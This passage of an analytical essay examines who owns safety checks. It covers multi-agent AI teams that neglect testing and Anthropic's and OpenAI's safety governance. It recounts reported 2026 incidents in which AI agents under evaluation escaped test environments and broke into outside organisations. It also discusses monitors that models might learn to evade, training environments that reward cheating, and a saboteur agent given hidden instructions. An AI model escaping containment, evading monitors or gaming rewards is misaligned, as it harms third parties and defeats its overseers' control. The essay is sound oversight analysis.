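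The labels could also exaggerate the share of the gain that the behaviours explain. The labelling model received each run's final results before the record, so it may have been more likely to label something an attempted fix in runs that ended well. Requiring a quotation for every positive label limits this problem but doesn't remove it. Even with perfect labels, the 95% confidence interval for the explained part of the gain runs from 0.108 to 0.308, so the true share could be as low as about 40%. People who don't know the results could relabel a sample of runs to check the figure.

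### A news recommender where the lead barely helped

The other programming task gave a much less encouraging result. The agents build a program that chooses 50 news articles to recommend from a set of 90, half of them misinformation. Their instructions are to include no more than 5% misinformation and get at least 5 million views in total. These goals conflict because misinformation attracts more views.

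A full list of 50 articles could not meet either goal, even on its own. Only 45 of the 90 articles are genuine, so any list of 50 is at least 10% misinformation. The 50 most viewed articles attract only about 4.3 million views, and 72% of them are misinformation. A program could meet the safety goal only by recommending fewer than 50 articles.

The safety score is one minus the share of misinformation. The table shows the average gains over the plain team alongside those from the sepsis task, but the two scores measure different things.

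| Arrangement | Sepsis | Recommender |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | +0.241 | +0.124 |
| Lead | +0.264 | +0.015 |
| Document | +0.152 | +0.053 |
| Group chat | +0.125 | +0.043 |
| Lead and document | +0.318 | +0.085 |

The lead alone removed less than one piece of misinformation from a list of 50, an effect too small to distinguish from chance. With two of the five models, teams with a lead did slightly worse than teams without one. The lead and document together removed about four pieces, compared with about six for a single agent. Just letting the agents talk to one another worked better than appointing a lead.

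The plain team had room to improve, since its lists contained 12 or 13 pieces of misinformation on average and only five were unavoidable. Model capability doesn't explain the pattern either, because Mythos Preview had by far the largest gap on the sepsis task but the smallest on this one, at 3 points. The other four models had gaps of 12 to 17 points here.

A more likely reason is that agents rarely noticed anything wrong. Averaged across the models, at least one agent in the plain team noticed harm in 27% of sepsis runs but only 7% of recommender runs, and with Mythos Preview no agent ever did. Testing, noticing and fixing explained little of the gains on the recommender task, and none of their estimated shares of those gains was statistically significant. The evidence that diffused responsibility makes teams do worse is therefore good for the sepsis task but weak for the recommender.

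A developer who appointed a safety lead because of the sepsis result would have seen little improvement on the recommender, but adding the document as well would have helped on both. A lead might need the document to know what counts as a failure, since a false article halfway down a list may look like any other output, whereas a missed sepsis case can kill a patient. There is only weak evidence for this explanation. The gains from the lead and the document add up to 0.068 when each is used alone, and the combination gained only slightly more, at 0.085.

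### An ethics lead outside the chain of command

Srinivasan and colleagues also returned to the ten consulting jobs, using teams of eleven or twelve agents. Here the lead was independent, outside the normal chain of delegation, and had explicit authority over the team. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored each final proposal for ethics from 1 to 7.

With Opus 4.1, the ethics lead alone raised the consulting team's score above a single agent's, and the team with both the lead and the document scored highest. The ethics lead was outside the chain of command, whereas the sepsis lead was one of the coders whose work it had to check. The consulting result fits the Columbia board's argument to NASA for independence but doesn't test it, because no consulting team had a lead inside the chain of command for comparison.

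The gaps were smaller with most of the other models, so a lead had less of a gap to close. The scores also exclude runs that produced no proposal. This removed 124 runs from one set of 150 single-agent runs, which used Sonnet 4.6 and instructions that put business first. If many of those agents were refusing an unethical job, the comparison omits the single agents' most cautious behavior.

### Other models and other teams

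All of Srinivasan's agents ran on Claude models. Claude models also labelled the behaviour and judged the consulting proposals. Two of the four researchers work at Anthropic, which makes Claude, and an Anthropic fellowship programme paid for the work. Anthropic has no obvious interest in reporting that teams of its agents miss most sepsis cases, and the researchers have published their code. But the study did not test other companies' models, and Shen and colleagues had already found that the gap varies a great deal between models. The gap can also return in later models. Opus 4.5 had almost no gap on Shen's version of the sepsis task, while the later Opus 4.6 had a gap of 35 points on Srinivasan's version.

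Shehata and Li (2026), in *The Bystander Effect in Multi-Agent Reasoning*, tested models from three companies. They told each model that other AI auditors were involved and showed it the auditors' supposed answer, which was always wrong. With two auditors, the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 on one set of problems fell from 100% to 43%. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro also lost accuracy, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 did not. The models may have been deferring to a majority instead of leaving work to others, so this is only indirect evidence about shared duties. Sonnet 4.6's steady accuracy is consistent with its tiny gap on the sepsis task, but on the recommender its single agents beat its teams by 14 points.

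Making everyone watch for problems can also reduce a team's output. In *Bad Apples in the Kitchen* (Heo, Kim and Suh, 2026), teams of four agents running on GPT-5.4-mini made soup in a simulated kitchen. In some teams, one agent had hidden instructions to disrupt the work. Telling the other agents to identify who was causing a breakdown, as well as point out the delay, helped against the saboteur that was hardest to spot. But the same instruction cut the output of teams with no saboteur by 37.5%. Looking for a culprit is different from running a safety test, though both take time from the main job. A single safety lead might limit that lost time to one agent.

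Giving an agent a title doesn't help with work that the agents can't do. In another of Anthropic's experiments, researchers made one agent the chief executive of a team building a game and told the rest to take assignments from it. The games were about as bad as those from teams without a chief executive, because the models had poor judgement about what makes a game playable. On the sepsis task, single agents had already shown that the model could test and improve the program, and the lead got the team to do this work, which it usually left undone.

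### From agents to people

The safety lead had the task and the authority to carry it out, two of the four things that can come with being named. Nobody would question it afterwards and it faced no penalty if patients died, so it was not accountable in Bovens's sense. As Anthropic puts it, agents like these have "no reputation to lose". The sepsis result suggests that the task and the authority can be enough to get a neglected check done. It doesn't show whether fining Dana or publishing her name would make her more careful.

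People may also respond differently from agents to being made safety lead. Srinivasan and colleagues point out that developers train agents to follow instructions closely, so a coder that stays within its part is often behaving as intended. A human engineer who sees a program send dying patients home might well speak up without being the safety lead, and naming one would then add less. But Dana has to remember her duty for months, while an agent has its instructions in front of it throughout a short project. She may also hesitate to rewrite a senior colleague's code. An agent acting as lead could rewrite another agent's code without upsetting anyone, so its authority is more complete than that of a circulating nurse who is officially allowed to stop a surgeon.

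The experiments don't show whether the lead needed both the duty to test the whole program and permission to edit every file, since it always received them together. Researchers could find out by adding just two more kinds of team. In one, the lead would have to test the whole program but could only report problems to the coders who caused them. In the other, one coder could edit every file but would have no duty to test anything. If the lead that could only report did as well as the original, a company could expect some benefit from making Dana responsible for the test even before it decided whether she could hold back a release.

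## Accountable safety roles at AI developers

Anthropic gives one named officer a say in whether it develops and releases a model, while OpenAI relies more on groups. In 2026 both companies disclosed that AI agents had broken into other organisations' computer systems during tests of the agents' hacking skills. The companies' accounts don't name the people involved, but they show a good deal about which checks had a clear owner.

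### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer

In 2023, Anthropic promised in the first version of its safety policy to appoint a Responsible Scaling Officer, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. The version that took effect in July 2026, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), makes this staff member responsible for carrying it out. The officer approves decisions to develop or release models, reviews major contracts, makes sure the safety work has enough resources, and decides what unclear parts of the policy mean.

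The approval is based on a Risk Report, which assesses how dangerous Anthropic's models are and how well its precautions work. After colleagues comment on the report, the chief executive and the officer decide whether it is adequate and whether the company's plans can go ahead. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body. The board and the trust must also approve the report if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models pose similar risks anyway.

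The officer therefore has a task and considerable authority, but less independence than NASA's technical authority was meant to have. The other approver is the chief executive, who is also responsible for the company's commercial success. The policy's governance section doesn't specify whom the officer reports to, and the approval procedure doesn't cover disagreements between the two. If the chief executive could replace an officer who refused, the officer's veto would be little more effective than Allan McDonald's objection to the Challenger launch.

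Anthropic has taken some precautions in case the officer fails. Staff can report suspected breaches of the policy anonymously, and can send these reports to an executive who doesn't answer to the officer. At least one board member receives any complaint about the officer, and the board gets a quarterly update on all reports. At least 200 employees can read the unredacted Risk Report, so they could notice if the officer approved a weak one.

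Outside scrutiny is more limited. About once a year, a third party reviews whether Anthropic followed the policy's main procedures, but not whether its decisions were right. The reviewer could confirm that the officer approved a Risk Report without judging whether the officer should have. Outside experts must review the report itself only in certain cases, such as when the trust asks them to. They receive it around the same time as the board and have 30 days to comment. By the time they comment, the chief executive and the officer have already made their decision.

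The officer's power also depends on the rules the officer can invoke. The original policy committed Anthropic to pause if it couldn't put adequate precautions in place before its models reached the next level of capability. The current one promises a delay only in certain situations, such as when Anthropic has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. Anthropic argues that if careful developers paused alone, the least careful ones would set the pace. Anthropic (2026) also clarifies in its log of changes that it remains free to pause whenever it sees fit. An officer who wants to stop a release may now have to persuade the chief executive that it is too risky, where the officer could once have cited a broken rule.

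### Lapses in the first year

In October 2024 Anthropic published a short list of instances in which it had not fully followed its own policy. It had finished one round of evaluations three days after the three-month deadline. Some evaluations had left out basic techniques for bringing out a model's full ability, such as getting it to reason step by step. The tests in one subject area were not designed to establish the safety margin that the policy mentioned. Anthropic had also replaced some tasks specified in the policy with ones it thought were better, without updating the text.

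Anthropic judged that none of these lapses created more than minimal risk. The three-day delay hardly matters, but the missing techniques are more worrying because a test without them may underestimate a model's abilities and make it look safer than it is. A record of completed evaluations would not reveal the problem.

Anthropic responded by extending the interval from three months to six, so that staff would not have to rush, and by promising to track compliance better. A longer interval may well produce better tests. But Anthropic itself wrote the rule, judged how serious the breach was, and then relaxed the rule. Naming an officer did not prevent every lapse, though we can't tell from this episode whether there would have been more without one.

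### OpenAI's advisory group and board committee

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of safety leaders from several departments, assesses what the most capable models can do and whether the safeguards are adequate. The group makes recommendations to the company's leadership, according to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board provides independent oversight.

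| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who judges the safeguards | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Safety Advisory Group |
| Who decides | The same two people | The company's leadership |
| Who oversees the decision | Board and Long-Term Benefit Trust | Safety and Security Committee |
| Lapses disclosed | Late and incomplete evaluations in the first year, break-ins during tests in 2026 | Warnings that did not stop tests before break-ins in 2026 |

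An advisory group is less likely than one officer to overlook a risk that only one specialist understands, and leaders who reject the group's advice must do so knowingly. But responsibility for the advice is spread across the group, which assesses the danger while others make the decision. Anthropic's arrangement makes it easier to identify who approved a model, but depends more on two people's judgement.

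Neither arrangement would necessarily have caught the 2026 failures. The model that did most of the damage at OpenAI was for internal research only, so OpenAI would never have had to decide whether to release it. The failures were in how the tests were run, by staff several levels below the people listed in the table.

### Three warnings at OpenAI

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, an online repository of AI models and data. OpenAI did not find out until a week later, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The dates below come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and, for June, from Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

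| Date | What staff saw | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw agents go online without permission, and one exchange messages that it should not have been able to | The significance did not reach the leaders who handled the July incident |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity | On-call staff decided that the evaluation could continue |
| 5 July | Heavy activity by agents had put an internal service out of action | The security team made repairs, and evaluations resumed |
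| 11–13 July | Nothing at the time, while agents broke into Hugging Face | Nothing |
| 19–20 July | A security alert flagged unusual activity | OpenAI began stopping evaluations and discovered the connection to Hugging Face |

The first sign came about six weeks before the break-in, the second two weeks before it and the third six days before it. In its summary, OpenAI accepts that some of these signs "should have triggered an earlier response".

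A team noticed the behaviour in May, on-call staff examined the alert in June, and the security team repaired the service in July. People acted on each warning, so this was different from a check that everyone left to someone else. But no one seems to have been responsible for asking whether, given all three warnings, the tests were still safe to run. The leaders who handled the July incident had the power to respond but lacked the information another team had gathered in May.

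OpenAI's summary refers to "an internal team" and to "leaders", but doesn't identify one person accountable for the evaluations. Appointing someone would help only if nobody had that role. If someone did and misjudged the risk, OpenAI would need to change what that person knew or how much they had to gain from letting the tests continue.

The on-call staff are the easiest people to blame, because they looked at the June alert and let the test run. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for this kind of position. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the passengers, a person in this position absorbs the blame when an automated system they had little control over fails. The on-call staff did have some control, since they decided not to stop the test. But they may not have known what the other team had seen a month earlier,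 and punishing them would not have got that information to the next person on call. In its summary, OpenAI doesn't single them out and attributes part of the incident to weaknesses in how the company escalated early warnings.

OpenAI already used AI monitors to read its models' written reasoning and flag dangerous plans, but it had not applied them to these evaluations. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. An alert would have prevented the break-in only if the team had stopped the test, and in June staff had received an alert and not stopped it. OpenAI refined its monitoring techniques with hindsight during the investigation, so the estimate may be too optimistic.

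### An unconfirmed assumption at Anthropic

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. It found three incidents, involving six of 141,006 test runs, according to figures quoted by Willison (2026). Claude models had gained access to the systems of three organisations. Anthropic had told the models they had no internet access, but they did, because of what it called "a misunderstanding between us and our evaluation partner".

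Each company could have assumed that the other had made sure the environment was offline. If so, responsibility was diffused between two organisations rather than among individual engineers, and neither organisation could see what the other was doing. Anthropic hasn't said whose job it was to confirm the connection was closed. The Responsible Scaling Officer reviews major contracts, but that is a very different task from testing a partner's network before each evaluation.

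Anthropic acknowledges in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the way the environment was set up. In a large effort to improve security that spring, it had moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, but the effort missed evaluations, especially those run by third parties. Apparently, none of the many people working on security had been assigned that area.

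The first review also missed an incident. *From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance* (Raftari, 2026) cites a Reuters report that Anthropic disclosed a fourth case on 9 September. It had happened in January and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic found it only after examining test sessions that the first review had left out. Raftari concludes that an audit's credibility is limited by its coverage.

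Even a small gap in coverage can matter when incidents are so rare. The first review found about one affected run in every 23,500. At that rate, 10,000 unexamined runs would have about a one-in-three chance of containing at least one more. This is a rough guide, because affected runs tend to cluster, but it means that the person responsible for a review has to account for every session as well as read the ones they have.

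Anthropic writes that its pre-release auditing of its models also did not reveal misbehaviour of such severity, and that it has since added tests aimed at it. Having a named person run the earlier tests more punctually would not have helped, because those tests were not designed to detect this misbehaviour.

Google has published less. Raftari describes press reports that Google's Gemini model accessed three real organisations in May 2026, during an evaluation by an outside company, Irregular. Google said that the model stopped in all three cases and that the organisations had been told. Google reportedly did not disclose the incidents at first because it judged they had caused no damage. Without a technical report from Google, outsiders can't tell who was supposed to check the evaluation environment or whether anyone did.

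### New rules for stopping a test

OpenAI has since promised clearer rules on when staff must escalate a concern, which teams must respond, and who can stop a test or approve restarting it. The rule on stopping and restarting tests responds to the fact that evaluations resumed after 5 July before anyone had understood the warnings. The board's safety committee oversaw the company's investigation, according to OpenAI (2026).

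The most promising change is a deadline for responding to the most severe alerts. A monitor pages safety, security and research staff at any hour, and OpenAI expects them to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. This reverses the burden of proof that Robert Lund felt before the Challenger launch, because the people who want to continue have to show that the alarm is false.

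The rule still gives the duty to teams. Three teams could each wait for another to press the button, or could disagree about whether the alarm is false. OpenAI is working on a system that would end an evaluation if nobody responds, but this wouldn't resolve a disagreement. The published outline doesn't specify whether a person or a team makes the final decision. Naming one person on each shift to make that decision would take little effort.

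Anthropic has asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced safeguards against hacking to adopt a set of practices. Partners should try to break their own test environment beforehand, confirm that each task can be solved, tell the model what is off limits, and run a monitor that ends the exercise if the model goes too far. These instructions make clear who does most of the work, but on the check that failed, Anthropic writes only that the configuration "should be verified before every evaluation begins". It presumably means by the partner, but doesn't say so. There has already been one misunderstanding about who had confirmed what, so it would be safer for each side to name a person responsible for the check and have a copy of the result. The same arrangement might have helped TSB's technology chief, whom a regulator fined for relying on a supplier's assurance.

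### When builders own the check

Anthropic's training process shows more clearly what happens when a check has an owner. A model learns by practising on thousands of simulated tasks, called environments. If an environment is broken, or rewards the model for cheating, the model can learn to cheat elsewhere. Anthropic's environments have owners, who the company says built them.

By spring 2026, the company was producing environments faster than it could check them. In April it froze changes for about a month and asked the owners to test and fix their work. During the freeze it flagged problems in more than 10% of the environments in use, and reinstated them only after someone had fixed them. It also rebuilt its review process and required every repaired environment to pass a new certification before returning to training.

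The owners had evidently not kept all of their environments in order while under pressure to produce new ones. The freeze gave them time to fix the faulty ones, and the certification kept those out until they were fixed. Anthropic introduced both measures at once, so readers can't tell from its account which mattered more. Owners who built an environment know it best but are also the most likely to think it is fine.

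Even with certification, some faulty environments stayed in training because human reviewers dismissed correct flags from automatic monitors as false alarms. Anthropic is tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag. It could also record who dismissed each flag and how often that person was wrong, much as participants in Cymek's experiment received feedback on their own performance.

### What the rules require

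The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, to which many leading developers have committed, comes closest to requiring one accountable person. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) describes the code as requiring companies that sign to define, allocate and document responsibility for assessing how well they identify, reduce and monitor serious risks. They must report the results to their board or an equivalent body. Companies decide who does the assessment and how, so one could apparently comply by assigning it to a department. The assessment requirement does not itself give anyone the power to stop a release.

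Rules for products on the market can also miss dangers that arise before release. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* points out that Europe's reporting rules may not cover the internal model that did most of the hacking.

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act drew on AI companies' own safety frameworks, according to GovAI. How Anthropic or OpenAI defines a safety role may therefore influence what other developers have to do, which is a reason to fill the gaps in those definitions.

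Courts may also treat voluntary standards as evidence of what a careful company would do. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) cites a 1932 American case about a tugboat without a working radio receiver. Most tugboats had none, but the court held that the owner should have had one because a radio was cheap compared with the cargo it could have saved. By the same reasoning, a developer could be negligent for not making anyone responsible for an important safety check, even if its competitors do the same, because naming someone takes almost no effort. None of the court decisions the paper discusses applies this reasoning to a safety role at an AI developer.

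Kierans and colleagues want developers to document their safety decisions and the reasons for them. They draw on research into nuclear power, where good records of who is accountable for preventing accidents can reduce a company's legal exposure and make insurance easier to get. They also warn that before the Fukushima disaster, Japanese companies complied with formal procedures while overlooking "uncomfortable knowledge". A legal reward for good documents could encourage companies either to record accountability carefully or to follow procedures while overlooking such knowledge, as critics of South Korea's law on fatal accidents have complained.

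### Departments that don't want the job

Outside the leading developers, responsibility is often unclear. For *Trust and Transparency in AI*, McCormack, Huyskes and colleagues (2025) interviewed 15 professionals in Ireland and the United Kingdom whose organisations use AI in their core business. Ten of them saw a need for clearer lines of responsibility, and ten described departments that did not communicate well with each other. Some said that departments saw AI compliance as paperwork that distracted them from their main work, and thought another department should be responsible for it.

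Participants also disagreed about who is accountable for an AI system that several companies have helped to build. Some were sure it was the company providing the system, and the EU's AI Act does place primary responsibility on the provider that puts the system on the market. Others found the division of responsibility unclear. Ten participants said they had to trust that other companies had complied. Anthropic and its evaluation partner had a similar problem, with more serious results.

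Naming an owner could settle some of these arguments, but the interviews suggest it could go wrong if the owner is rewarded for a pass. Employees' bonuses often depended on their systems passing a certification, which gave them a reason to do the minimum or even lie. If Dana got a bonus whenever a model passed her test, making her accountable for the test would make it less trustworthy. She would need a reward that did not depend on the result, or a reviewer with no stake in it.

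McCormack and colleagues recruited a small sample through their own professional networks. It included security staff and data analysts but no machine-learning engineers. Their interviews are good evidence that the problem exists, but not of how common it is, and they didn't test whether companies with clear owners complied better.

Three participants said their organisations had formed AI councils or steering committees with members from several departments. A committee can bring together people who would otherwise not talk, which OpenAI needed in July, but its members may each expect someone else to follow up.

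### Internal audit

An internal audit department checks how well a company controls its risks and reports directly to the board. That gives it more independence than Anthropic's officer appears to have. One person, the chief audit executive, usually runs the department, so there is still a named person accountable. But this person judges whether other people's checks work and normally can't stop a release.

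Gomez and colleagues distinguish audits by what they examine. Testing a model directly gives the clearest evidence about its dangers, but is expensive and goes out of date quickly. Auditing the systems around it, such as monitoring and incident response, costs less and stays valid for longer. Auditing governance costs the least and stays valid longest. A governance audit examines who can decide what, how concerns reach those people, and whether anyone can override a safety decision. Gomez and colleagues found little evidence that developers' current outside assessments cover governance.

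Auditors reviewing OpenAI's governance in early 2026 might have asked how a researcher who saw an agent misbehave would alert the people who could stop a test. Auditors reviewing its monitoring might have noticed that the monitors did not cover evaluations. Either audit could have helped even if nobody foresaw the break-in.

Audits are much less useful once trouble has started. Leading developers released a major model about every 110 days, according to figures cited by Gomez and colleagues, so an annual audit would happen only once every three releases. At OpenAI, less than seven weeks passed between the first warning and the break-in. Auditors could review more often, but that takes up the time of the people who run the tests. Auditors also need access to sensitive information, which creates a security risk.

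### Automatic gates

An automatic gate blocks work until a check has passed, or stops it when something goes wrong. Anthropic now has a monitor that checks for attempts by a model to escape its test environment. When it detects one, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Unlike a surgical checklist led by a junior nurse, the gate doesn't depend on someone having the courage to interrupt, and it works equally well at any hour.

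The obvious drawback of a gate is false alarms. If it wrongly stopped one run in a thousand, it would have interrupted about 141 of the 141,006 runs that Anthropic reviewed. At half an hour each, staff would need about 70 hours to examine them. Preventing a break-in is well worth that time, but people who have dismissed 140 false alarms may be quick to dismiss the next alarm.

When gates are used in training, a model could also learn to avoid whatever triggers them. Anthropic says it modified its monitor for training to avoid giving models an incentive to evade it.

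A gate also works only where somebody has installed it. OpenAI had effective monitors before the incident but had not applied them to these evaluations. Somebody has to decide what the gate covers, who may override it and when work can restart. The table compares how each approach might have helped with the failures of 2026. Its entries are judgements that nobody has tested.

| Failure | Named owner who can stop the test | Internal audit | Automatic gate |
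|---|---|---|---|
| May's warning did not reach the leaders who needed it | Helps if staff know whom to tell | Could find the gap beforehand | Helps if it covers the test |
| On-call staff let a test continue in June | Helps if the owner knows about earlier warnings | Too slow | Stops the test by default |
| Evaluations resumed in July | Owner can refuse to restart them | Too slow | No help if staff can switch it back on |
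| A partner's test environment was online | Makes confirming it someone's job | Could find that nobody had the job | Blocks the test until the check passes |
| A review left out some sessions | Little help if the owner shares the blind spot | Can check coverage independently | Can compare the sessions reviewed with the full list |

A named owner seems most useful when someone has to combine scattered warnings or decide whether to restart, while a gate seems better for routine checks that people forget and emergencies in which they hesitate. The owner would need the power to act on their findings, as the safety lead had in the experiment on teams of AI agents, and should not be someone whose project a pause would delay.

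### Missing completion rates

No AI developer appears to publish completion rates for required safety checks broken down by whether a person, a team or an automatic gate is responsible for them. Anthropic's list of lapses from its first year comes closest, but it doesn't give the total number of checks or identify who was responsible for the ones that went wrong. The incident reports describe only failures, so they don't show how often an on-call engineer stopped a dangerous test in time.

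Anthropic could add these figures to its yearly procedural review with little extra work. For each type of owner, it would need to count the checks that were due, the ones finished on time, and the ones that used the full method. The last count would have revealed the missing techniques in 2024, which a tally of completed evaluations would not.

A developer could also run a trial, randomly assigning half of its new training environments to a named reviewer who had not built them and the other half to a review team. If 90% of checks with a named reviewer were properly finished on time, compared with 80% for the team, about 200 environments in each half would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The developer could plant known faults in some environments to test whether reviewers were finding problems or only finishing sooner.
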